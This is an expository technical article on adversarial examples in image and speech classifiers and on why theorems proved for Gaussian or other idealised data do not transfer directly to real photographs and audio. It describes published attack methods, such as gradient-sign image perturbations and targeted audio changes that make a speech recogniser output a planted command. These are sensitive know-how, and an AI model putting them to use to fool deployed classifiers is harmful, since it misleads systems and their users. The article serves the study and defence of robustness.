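# Adversarial examples in natural images and speech: why results proved for Gaussian data do not carry over directly

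## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and data distributions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, which involve photographs, two pictures look the same to a person, but an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) labels the first correctly and the second as something else. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Despite more than a decade of work on defences, neural networks remain far less robust than human vision, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

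Theorists often pick an idealised data distribution, meaning the probability law from which inputs come, and prove that adversarial examples must exist on it or that avoiding them takes a great deal of data. Common choices include the Gaussian, or normal, distribution and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. Photographs and recorded speech follow none of these, and nobody can write down the distributions they do follow. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved a theorem of this type for random strings of bits and stated that neither their bounds nor the others then known covered the distributions that generate images or voices.

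### An image and a recording

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to change how GoogLeNet, a neural network, classified it. For each number in the picture, they computed whether raising it would raise the network's loss, the penalty that training reduces. They then moved every number by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so the new picture looks identical to the old one. The network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (reported in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

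Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect on a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (no ink) to 1. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

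For speech, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong sentences at random for each, and searched for a small change to the sound that would make DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence exactly. They succeeded every time, and each example took about an hour of computing. In a pair of recordings on the paper's web page (Carlini, *Audio Adversarial Examples*), DeepSpeech transcribes the original as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the altered version as "okay google browse to evil dot com". A careful listener can hear the difference. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, said that people easily notice such changes, and developed a method that hides the change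 where listeners are least likely to hear it.

### Inputs as vectors

An image classifier receives a picture as a vector, a list of n numbers that can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Pictures in ImageNet, a larger collection, have 150,528 numbers at the size that networks commonly use.

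A sound recording can also be treated as a point in space, with one dimension per sample. Carlini and Wagner's recordings have 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), each a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. One second of speech is a point in 16,000 dimensions, and a five-second sentence is a point in 80,000.

A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. An adversarial example is a point just across a boundary from an ordinary input. This description fits speech recognisers less well, because they have far too many possible transcriptions to list, but an adversarial example is still a nearby point with a different output.

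### Perturbation budgets and adversarial risk

The perturbation δ = x′ − x is the difference between the changed input x′ and the original input x. Most work measures δ in one of two ways. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, so each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

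The norm matters when comparing a theorem with an experiment. If each of an image's 3,072 coordinates moves by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead change one colour value from 0 to 1 and leave most of the picture alone, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would not allow. A bound proved for one norm must therefore be converted before it is applied to the other, and converting it can weaken it by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of coordinates.

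For audio, Carlini and Wagner used a relative version of ℓ∞, which compares the loudest sample of the change with the loudest sample of the recording, in decibels. Their average was −31 dB, so the peak of the change was about one thirty-fifth of the peak of the speech. By this measure, a loud recording allows a larger absolute change than a quiet one.

Let h(x) be the label the classifier assigns to an input x, and c(x) the true label. The risk is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for an input x drawn from the data distribution. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define adversarial risk as the probability that some x′ within distance ε of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Adversarial risk equals ordinary risk when ε = 0 and cannot decrease as ε increases. An adversarial example counts if it exists, even if no practical search would find it.

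Experimenters usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. They cannot try every perturbation within the allowed size, so they run a set of strong attacks and measure accuracy against those. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper limit, because a better attack may cause more errors. They report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unchanged pictures and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The upper limit can be well above the true value. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein built a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, ran it on more than 50 defended models, and found many published figures too high by over ten percentage points.

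The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs perturbed to make it fail. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to ordinary examples and half to adversarial ones that they recomputed as the model changed. On MNIST, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from their one-step method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Madry and colleagues later formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem, which involves finding the change within the budget that raises the loss most for each training input, then adjusting the model to lower that worst-case loss. A recent variant, from *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), reaches 90.61% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures and 61.32% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, so it still misclassifies more than a third of the test pictures under attack.

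### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The condition h(x′) ≠ c(x′) is one of three in common use. Diochnos and colleagues sorted them by what the classifier's output on the changed input must differ from.

| Name | x′ is an adversarial example if | Can a perfect classifier have any? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the answer changes | Yes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer is wrong for the original's label | Yes |
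| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the changed input's own label | No |

Under the last definition, the attacker has to push x into the error region, the set of inputs on which the classifier is wrong. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, so its adversarial risk under this definition is zero. It can still look vulnerable under the other two definitions. If a change within the budget turns a handwritten 3 into a real 8, the classifier answers "8", and both definitions count that as a successful attack.

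The three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input and no change within the budget can alter the true label. Both conditions nearly hold for small budgets on photographs, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

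Outside photographs, the prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed random strings of bits, where the true rule is "yes if all the bits on a certain list are 1" and the learned rule has the same form with a different list. Suppose the true list has 3 bits and the learned list has 100. Changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flipped bits on average. Reaching the error region takes at most 4, because the attacker need only set the true rule's few bits to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule's answer stays "no". This classifier would be very robust under the prediction-change definition but fragile under the error-region definition.

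Experimenters usually cannot measure the error-region version because nobody has labelled the changed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 uses the original picture's label instead. Several of the theorems use the error region, so comparing them with benchmark figures requires assuming that the budget is too small to change what a picture shows.

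### The Gaussian in many dimensions

An isotropic Gaussian has the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. A sample centred on zero has n coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

A sample's squared distance from the centre averages nσ², because each of its n squared coordinates averages σ². The distance itself is close to σ√n and varies little between samples. For σ = 1, Wegner (2021) proves in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* that the average distance differs from √n by at most 1/√n, and that the variance of the distance is at most 2 in any dimension. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, where √n = 100, 100 random points had an average distance of 100.03.

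A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 dimensions, so √n is about 55.4. Gaussian samples with this many dimensions therefore lie in a thin shell about 55.4σ from the centre, and the standard deviation of their distance from the centre is at most 1.41σ. Practically none lie near the centre, even though the probability density is highest there.

A sample's position along any single direction fixed in advance follows a one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whether the space has two dimensions or 3,072. About 95% of samples therefore lie within 2σ of a flat boundary through the centre, and half lie within 0.67σ, even though in 3,072 dimensions the samples are about 55σ from the centre. The distance from the centre combines thousands of small perpendicular components, only one of which is the distance to the boundary.

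This also explains much of the difference between noise and attack. Noise with standard deviation s in each coordinate has a length of about s√n, but it typically moves the input only about s towards a given flat boundary. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can make the whole change in that direction, so a change √n times shorter moves the input just as far towards it. √n is 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Almost all samples lie near a half-space, which is also the simplest example of concentration of measure, the property used to prove the theorems in which adversarial examples are unavoidable.

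### When a theorem carries over

Suppose CIFAR-10 pictures followed an isotropic Gaussian distribution with σ = 0.25. A typical picture would lie 13.9 from the average picture, but half of all pictures would lie within 0.17 of any flat boundary through that average. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, a change of length 0.17 is about 0.003 per number, less than one step of an 8-bit file. A classifier with such a boundary would be very fragile, and training could fix this only by moving the boundary.

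The conclusion depends on more than the mean and the variance. With both unchanged, the pictures could instead form two clumps along the direction that crosses the boundary, one at −0.25 and the other at +0.25, with nothing in between. The standard deviation in that direction would still be 0.25, but no picture would lie within 0.17 of the boundary, so a classifier whose boundary runs through the gap would be perfectly robust at that budget. At a budget of 0.5, the difference nearly disappears, because the attacker can move every picture in the clumps and about 95% of the Gaussian ones across the boundary.

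A theorem carries over to a new distribution when its premises hold there at the scale of the perturbations in question. A rough resemblance to a bell curve is weak evidence about how the data behave under changes of a few grey levels. Researchers have to measure the real data at that scale, in the norm the theorem uses. Mahloujifar and colleagues set out to do so because the impossibility results rest on assumptions that may fail for the data people care about. Seven years later, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still found such checks rare.

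If a theorem proves that adversarial examples are unavoidable for data with a certain distribution, and photographs do not have that distribution, then the theorem leaves open whether a robust image classifier can exist. The standard CIFAR-10 network, with 0% robust accuracy, is vulnerable in either case. If photographs do have that distribution, the theorem explains this vulnerability and implies that no classifier can avoid it.

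It also matters what is assumed to be Gaussian. It may be the data, as in the examples above, and photographs and speech can violate that assumption. It may be noise that an experimenter adds to a real photograph, in which case the noise is Gaussian by construction and the photograph can come from any distribution. Or it may be the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which many theorists model as random draws. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise makes a claim about most networks of a certain design, and measuring photographs does not test that kind of claim.

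## Theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable for idealised data

Most proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable share one argument, which bounds how much of the data lies within distance ε of a set the attacker wants to reach, such as the error region. For some distributions, nearly all of the data lies within ε of any set that is not tiny, whatever its shape. Training can then change which inputs a classifier gets wrong, but unless it makes the error region tiny, nearly all inputs will still be within ε of an error.

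### The concentration function

For a set A of inputs, let A(ε) be the enlarged set, which contains every point within distance ε of A. The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that A(ε) can have when A has probability at least α:

h(α, ε) = min P(A(ε)), over all sets A with P(A) ≥ α.

Its two arguments distinguish this function from the classifier h(x). It depends on the data distribution and on how one measures distance, not on any classifier.

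The link to adversarial examples takes two lines. Let E be the error region, so that P(E) is the risk. An attacker with budget ε succeeds on exactly those inputs that lie within ε of E, so

adversarial risk = P(E(ε)) ≥ h(risk, ε).

Concentration of measure means that h(α, ε) is close to 1 even when α is small and ε is small compared with the typical distance between samples. An attack can then make a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs wrong on nearly all of them. If the risk is exactly zero, E is empty and the inequality gives no useful bound.

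### The isotropic Gaussian

For most distributions nobody can calculate h. The isotropic Gaussian with Euclidean distance is an exception:

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This result is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) credits it to Borell and to Sudakov and Tsirelson.

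A half-space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The half-space where the first coordinate is below t has probability Φ(t/σ). Enlarging it by ε moves the boundary by ε and raises the probability to Φ((t + ε)/σ), as in the formula. The hard part of the theorem is proving that no other set of the same probability gains less probability when enlarged by ε. A classifier whose errors are scattered in small pockets is therefore at least as vulnerable as one with the same error rate whose errors all lie beyond a single flat boundary, and usually more so.

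Suppose a classifier has 1% error, with σ = 1 and n = 3,072, the number of dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the formula gives h(0.01, 2.33) = Φ(0) = 0.5 and h(0.01, 4.65) = 0.99. At least half of all points therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. A typical point has length 55, so these distances are about 4% and 8% of its length.

The dimension n does not appear in the formula, but the typical length of an input grows like √n, so the attack becomes smaller relative to the input as n increases. Lowering the error rate increases the distance to an error only slowly. Going from one error per hundred inputs to one per million roughly doubles the distance, and half of all points still lie within 4.75 of an error.

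These results are for the ℓ2 norm. The guarantee is far weaker for an ℓ∞ budget, because the errors could all lie beyond a threshold on a single coordinate, and changing the other 3,071 coordinates would then not help the attacker. With σ = 0.25 and the usual budget of 8/255, such a classifier with 1% error has an adversarial risk of only 1.4%.

### Concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a two-class task in which each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which. When the number of dimensions n is large, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is close to normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so the sphere behaves much like a Gaussian with a small σ.

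They prove that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, where p is at least one half and less than 1, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. For a given accuracy, this distance is largest when the misclassified points form a cap, the piece of the sphere that a half-space cuts off.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack that moved points along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For comparison, Φ⁻¹(p)/√n is about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and each time the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest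 possible for that network's error rate. The theorem therefore accounts for nearly all of the vulnerability on this data.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, though, and this task can be solved perfectly. A boundary at radius 1.15 separates the spheres and stays 0.15 away from both. One of the three designs, a simple network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, reached perfect accuracy with unlimited training data and so had no adversarial examples on the spheres. With only a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of the 500 coefficients that shape the ellipsoid were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. Errors therefore existed, although random testing had practically no chance of finding one.

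Gilmer and colleagues then checked whether a similar bound could hold for the MNIST digits, which, unlike points on a sphere, vary more in some directions than in others. They built an artificial error region from a half-space along one of the directions in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to it was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. Errors could therefore be five times as far away at a similar error rate, so the geometry of the digits does not make the network's nearby errors unavoidable.

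### Any concentrated distribution

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) replaces the specific distribution with a single assumption, that h(1/2, ε) is close to 1 for a small ε. This means that nearly all the probability lies within distance ε of any set that has half of it.

If the risk is greater than 1 − h(1/2, b) for some budget b, then the adversarial risk at b is more than one half. Otherwise, the points farther than b from every error would have probability at least one half. Enlarging that set by b would cover probability at least h(1/2, b), leaving less probability outside than the errors have. Some error would then lie within b of a point in the original set, which is a contradiction. Since the error region enlarged by b has probability more than one half, enlarging it by a further b′ shows that the adversarial risk at b + b′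 is at least h(1/2, b′). For the Gaussian with 1% error, each of the two steps requires a budget of 2.33, which gives the total of 4.65 calculated above.

Many textbook distributions meet the assumption. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the sphere, the Gaussian, the uniform distribution on the unit cube and, if distance is measured by the number of coordinates changed, every distribution with independent coordinates. In the last case, a bound by Talagrand shows that with 3,072 coordinates and 1% error, changing 169 coordinates is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. Each coordinate can have any distribution, but the attacker must be free to change the chosen ones by any amount. The coordinates must also be independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

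The same paper speculates that natural distributions are more likely than not to be concentrated in this way, but it leaves images to future work. A year later, Mahloujifar and other colleagues measured concentration on image collections.

An attacker can use a nearby error only if a search can find it. For data with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in time polynomial in the dimension, as long as the classifier's error rate is not negligible. The existence theorems for other distributions do not guarantee that nearby errors can be found this efficiently.

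### A condition on each class

The spheres show that a distribution can fall into well-separated parts and still trap a classifier that errs inside one of them. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, made this general by putting the condition on each class separately. The condition is Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. If μ is the distribution of one class, then every other distribution ν must satisfy

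W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ √(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn ν into μ. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much the probabilities under ν differ from those under μ. In words, a distribution whose probabilities differ little from those of μ must also be close to μ in space.

The proof restricts μ to two sets: the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the inputs that stay correct under every change up to ε. Restricting μ to a set of probability p gives a relative entropy of ln(1/p). The two sets are at least ε apart, so by the triangle inequality

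ε ≤ σ √(2 ln(1/error)) + σ √(2 ln(1/robust accuracy)).

Once ε is larger than the first term, the upper limit on robust accuracy falls as ε grows. With σ = 1 and 1% error, the limit is 50% at ε = 4.21 and 1% at ε = 6.07. The exact Gaussian formula gives 50% at ε = 2.33 and 1% at ε = 4.65. The general bound is looser because it covers many more distributions.

Those distributions include Gaussians with correlated coordinates (where σ² must be at least the largest variance in any direction), uniform distributions on spheres and on the cube, and any distribution made by passing a Gaussian through a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. If we multiply a suitable density by a factor that varies at most twofold, the inequality still holds with σ doubled.

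Dohmatob also trained a network on MNIST to 98% accuracy and attacked it with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. Its accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed past a threshold, as it did for a network trained on simulated Gaussian data. Dohmatob took this as a sign that MNIST might be concentrated too. This is weak evidence, because one network's curve doesn't show how far away another classifier's errors could be. The half-space of Gilmer and colleagues addresses that question for the ℓ2 norm, and it suggests that MNIST is not concentrated in that norm.

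### Smooth generators

The bounds above do not apply to a perfect classifier. Two results avoid this limitation by starting from the set of all inputs to which the classifier assigns a label other than a given one. If the classifier often uses two or more labels, that set is large even when every answer is right.

Fawzi and colleagues model a picture as g(z), where z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, called latent variables, and g is a generator, such as a neural network trained to produce realistic pictures. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest version means that moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt, for some constant L.

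Any classifier of pictures also divides the space of latent variables, whose distribution is exactly Gaussian, into one region per label. With two equally common labels, each region has probability one half, and the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 2Φ(η/L) − 1 of all pictures lie within a distance η of a picture with the other label. This fraction is 95% at η = 2L. For any number of labels, if none has probability above one half, the paper gives the lower bound 1 − √(π/2) exp(−(η/L)²/2), which is 83% at the same distance. If the pictures are scaled to have the same average length as z, a typical one has length about √d, so a change of 2L is relatively small when d is large and L is not.

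Similar reasoning applies to transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of pictures, the bound on the fraction of pictures where the same change alters both answers is only 2δ lower than the bound for one classifier.

This theorem uses the prediction-change definition, and the altered picture is always one that the generator could have produced. If the classifier is perfect, its answer changes only when the true label changes, so the result then means that the classes themselves come very close together. The bound also applies to people, since they are classifiers too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore point out that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot be described by a smooth generator with a great many latent variables, as the theorem assumes.

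They also calculated the bound for a generator with 100 latent variables trained on CIFAR-10. For at least a quarter of the generated pictures, a change of at most 10% of the typical picture length must be enough to change the label. In their attacks, the corresponding distance was about 0.02% of that length for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one (0.8% when the generator had to be able to produce the altered picture). The bound is therefore about 50 times the distance measured for the adversarially trained network. Even if the generator described CIFAR-10 exactly, the bound would not explain most of the fragility of these networks.

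### Bounded densities on the unit cube

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studies data in the unit cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It assumes that each class has a probability density of at most U everywhere. U has its lowest possible value, 1, when a class is spread uniformly over the whole cube, and it rises as the class is concentrated in a smaller part of the cube.

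Choose a class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half the cube's volume. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a differently labelled point, with probability at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

Points with other labels fill at least half the cube. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube shows that the region farther than ε from all of them has volume at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). Only members of the class in that region have no adversarial example within ε. Because the class's density never exceeds U, the fraction of the class there is at most U times the region's volume.

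When U = 1, a budget of 1 is enough to make 99.97% of the class vulnerable. For comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 when n = 3,072. But U can be enormous in so many dimensions. Suppose a class is spread evenly over the pictures whose values all lie in a range of length 0.99. Its density, and therefore U, is 0.99 to the power −3,072, or about 2.6 × 10¹³, and the bound gives no guarantee until the budget reaches about 2.1. With a range of length 0.5, the budget must reach about 18. Such classes may still be vulnerable at smaller budgets, but the theorem does not prove it. If a class lies on a surface of lower dimension, it has no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to every pixel, which makes U finite.

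The bound is also almost uninformative for ℓ∞. It has the same form as for ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1 can turn any image into any other. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that grow almost as slowly as the bound allows, so a better proof could not strengthen the bound much.

More pixels do not by themselves make a classifier more fragile. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with enlarged MNIST digits, in which a block of b × b identical pixels replaces each original pixel. They proved that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier becomes exactly b times longer. The pictures also become b times longer in ℓ2, so the relative size of the change stays the same. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10 pictures, yet classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues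 attribute part of this difference to a lower U for CIFAR-10. This is plausible, but they inferred the lower U from the weaker correlation between neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 and did not estimate U itself.

The results differ in what they assume and in whether a perfect classifier could escape them:

| Result | Assumption about the data | An attack succeeds if | Covers a perfect classifier? |
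|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two concentric spheres | it reaches the error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The whole distribution is concentrated | it reaches the error region | No |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | the answer is wrong for the original's class | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with Gaussian latent variables | the answer changes | Yes |
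| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a bounded density on the cube | the answer is wrong for the original's class | Yes |

Mahloujifar and colleagues also extend their method to the prediction-change definition, under which it no longer matters whether the classifier's answers are right.

### Three properties called concentration

Writers on this subject use "concentration" for three different properties, and mixing them up can reverse a conclusion.

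Concentration of measure is the property that the function h describes, and it makes robustness harder to achieve.

Concentration of log-probability means that almost all samples have nearly the same log-probability per dimension. A high-dimensional isotropic Gaussian has this property because its log-density depends only on the squared distance from the centre, which varies little relative to its mean. In 3,072 dimensions, the log-density per dimension has a standard deviation of about 0.013.

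Localisation means that most of a class's probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. Shafahi and colleagues call such classes "highly concentrated" and expect them to be relatively safe, because U is large, which weakens their bound. Mahloujifar and colleagues use "concentrated" differently, to describe a distribution on which no classifier with errors can be robust.

A mixture of two narrow Gaussian clusters shows that the three properties are distinct. The clusters are equally likely and lie in the unit cube, each with σ = 0.01. Their centres are a distance of 1 apart, which in 3,072 dimensions requires a difference of only 0.018 in every coordinate. Nearly all samples have the same log-probability per dimension and lie in a minute fraction of the cube's volume, but the mixture lacks concentration of measure. A half-space whose boundary runs midway between the clusters contains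 one of them and has probability one half, and enlarging it by 0.3 adds almost no probability. If the clusters are the two classes, a classifier with that boundary is robust at a budget of 0.3.

Concentration of measure still holds inside each cluster. If a classifier gets 1% of a cluster wrong, 99% of that cluster lies within 0.05 of an error, so even rare mistakes make most of the cluster vulnerable, although a perfect classifier remains safe. Unlike the pair of clusters, the uniform distribution on the cube has concentration of measure as a whole but no localisation.

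### The premises that real data must meet

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, October 2026) keeps the premises of these theorems. It models the data as a density on a smooth, compact surface and analyses how the vulnerable share of inputs grows as the budget rises from δ to δ + t. For small t, the newly vulnerable share in each regular region grows like a power of t. In the ordinary case the power is 1, so doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable share. The power is higher where vulnerability spreads from a set of lower dimension, such as a place where several boundaries meet.

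These laws describe how a given classifier fails, but they don't set a minimum that holds for every classifier. Huang points to earlier work for such bounds, including that of Fawzi and colleagues. The theory also assumes, among other things, that the surface is smooth and that the distance to the boundary increases regularly as one moves along the surface.

For the theorems to apply to photographs or recordings, the data would have to meet these conditions:

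- For the general argument, h(risk, ε) must be close to 1 at the classifier's actual error rate and the attacker's actual budget, in the norm that the attacker uses.
- For the exact Gaussian formula, the data must follow an isotropic Gaussian. With correlated coordinates, the direction of largest variance sets the limit.
- For the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, the whole distribution must have no gaps wider than the budget that split it into sizeable parts. Dohmatob's version allows gaps between classes but not within one.
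- For the results that count changed coordinates, the coordinates must be independent.
- For the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, a smooth generator must produce the data from Gaussian latent variables, and its constant L must be small compared with the length of a typical input.
- For the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, each class must have a density whose maximum U is small enough for the budget. Roughly, ln U must be below 2πε².

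## Learning to separate two Gaussian classes

Given a classifier's error rate, concentration theorems bound how far its errors can be from the data. Other results concern how many training examples a learner needs to become robust, and how much ordinary accuracy it loses in doing so. Most of these results are for data in which each class has a Gaussian distribution. In this literature, d is the number of coordinates in an input, and n, which stood for that number above, is the number of training examples.

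### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An input of class y is the class mean, yθ, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner does not know θ, which has d coordinates and a length of about √d, so each coordinate is typically about 1 in size. The attacker can change each coordinate of an input by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit) and succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the original input's class.

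Suppose that σ = 4 and that every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. A single coordinate then says very little about the class, because the class means differ by only 2 in that coordinate, half the standard deviation σ. Thousands of coordinates together are very informative, and a learner can use them after seeing just one training example (x, y). It takes w = yx as its estimate of θ and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of the score w·x′, the sum of the products of the corresponding coordinates of w and x′.

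Both w and x′ contain θ (with a plus or minus sign in x′) and noise, so their product has a part that favours the correct answer, θ·θ = d, and several random parts. When σ is large, the biggest random part is the product of the two noise terms, a sum of d independent terms that partly cancel, so its standard deviation is only σ²√d. The classifier is nearly always right if σ²√d is well below d, which means that σ must be at most a small multiple of d^(1/4). With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and σ = 4, it typically gets about one input in 2,500 wrong.

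An ℓ∞ attacker can push the score towards the wrong answer by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. Noise in w mostly cancels in the score, but it increases this sum because absolute values can't cancel. The sum is 3,072 for the true θ and about 10,100 for the one-example estimate. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can therefore subtract about 5,050 from a typical score of 3,072, and the classifier gets about 98% of inputs wrong. Averaging yx over more examples reduces the noise in w, and the robust error falls to about 26% with four examples and 0.8% with eight.

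Schmidt and colleagues proved that if σ is at most a certain multiple of d^(1/4) and the budget ε is at most 1/4, averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√d gives a robust error of at most 1%. One example is still enough when ε is at most a quarter of d^(−1/4).

They also proved that no other learning method can do much better, using an argument sketched in the longer version of the paper. They draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's knowledge of θ is described by a Gaussian centred on a best guess, z. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 are Gaussian with mean z, and new inputs of class −1 are Gaussian with mean −z and the same variance. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. Both classes then have the same distribution,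 centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than chance.

With few examples, every coordinate of z is small. The coordinates have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is roughly √(2 ln d) times that. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the attack therefore works as long as n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. This bound matches the number of examples that averaging needs, except for the logarithm.

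The logarithm matters for inputs the size of real images. With d = 3,072, σ = 4 and one example, the largest coordinate of z is typically about 0.9, so the proof gives almost no guarantee at a budget of 0.5, where the one-example classifier fails badly. The proof does explain transferability in this model, since the same change works against every learning method and on all inputs of a class.

### Coordinates with only two values

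Schmidt and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian distribution with a Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of an input and of θ is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of the input agrees with the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example again gives 99% accuracy by the same rule as before. Linear classifiers, which take the sign of a weighted sum, again need on the order of √d examples (up to a logarithmic factor) to be robust at budgets comparable to τ.

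Thresholding the input before classifying it removes the gap. The learner replaces every negative coordinate with −1 and every other coordinate with +1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that started at +1 or −1, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1% at any such budget.

The contrast with Gaussian data is clearest when the means and variances are the same. With d = 3,072 and τ = 0.125, each coordinate agrees with yθ with probability 0.625, and the one-example rule with thresholding misclassifies far fewer than 1% of inputs, attacked or not. If the inputs are instead Gaussian with the same variances and the same class means, which are 0.25 in size in every coordinate, ordinary accuracy barely changes. But an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can move both class means to zero, and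 then no classifier does better than chance, however much data it has learned from. Thresholding doesn't help because many Gaussian coordinates lie close to zero, where a small change reverses their sign.

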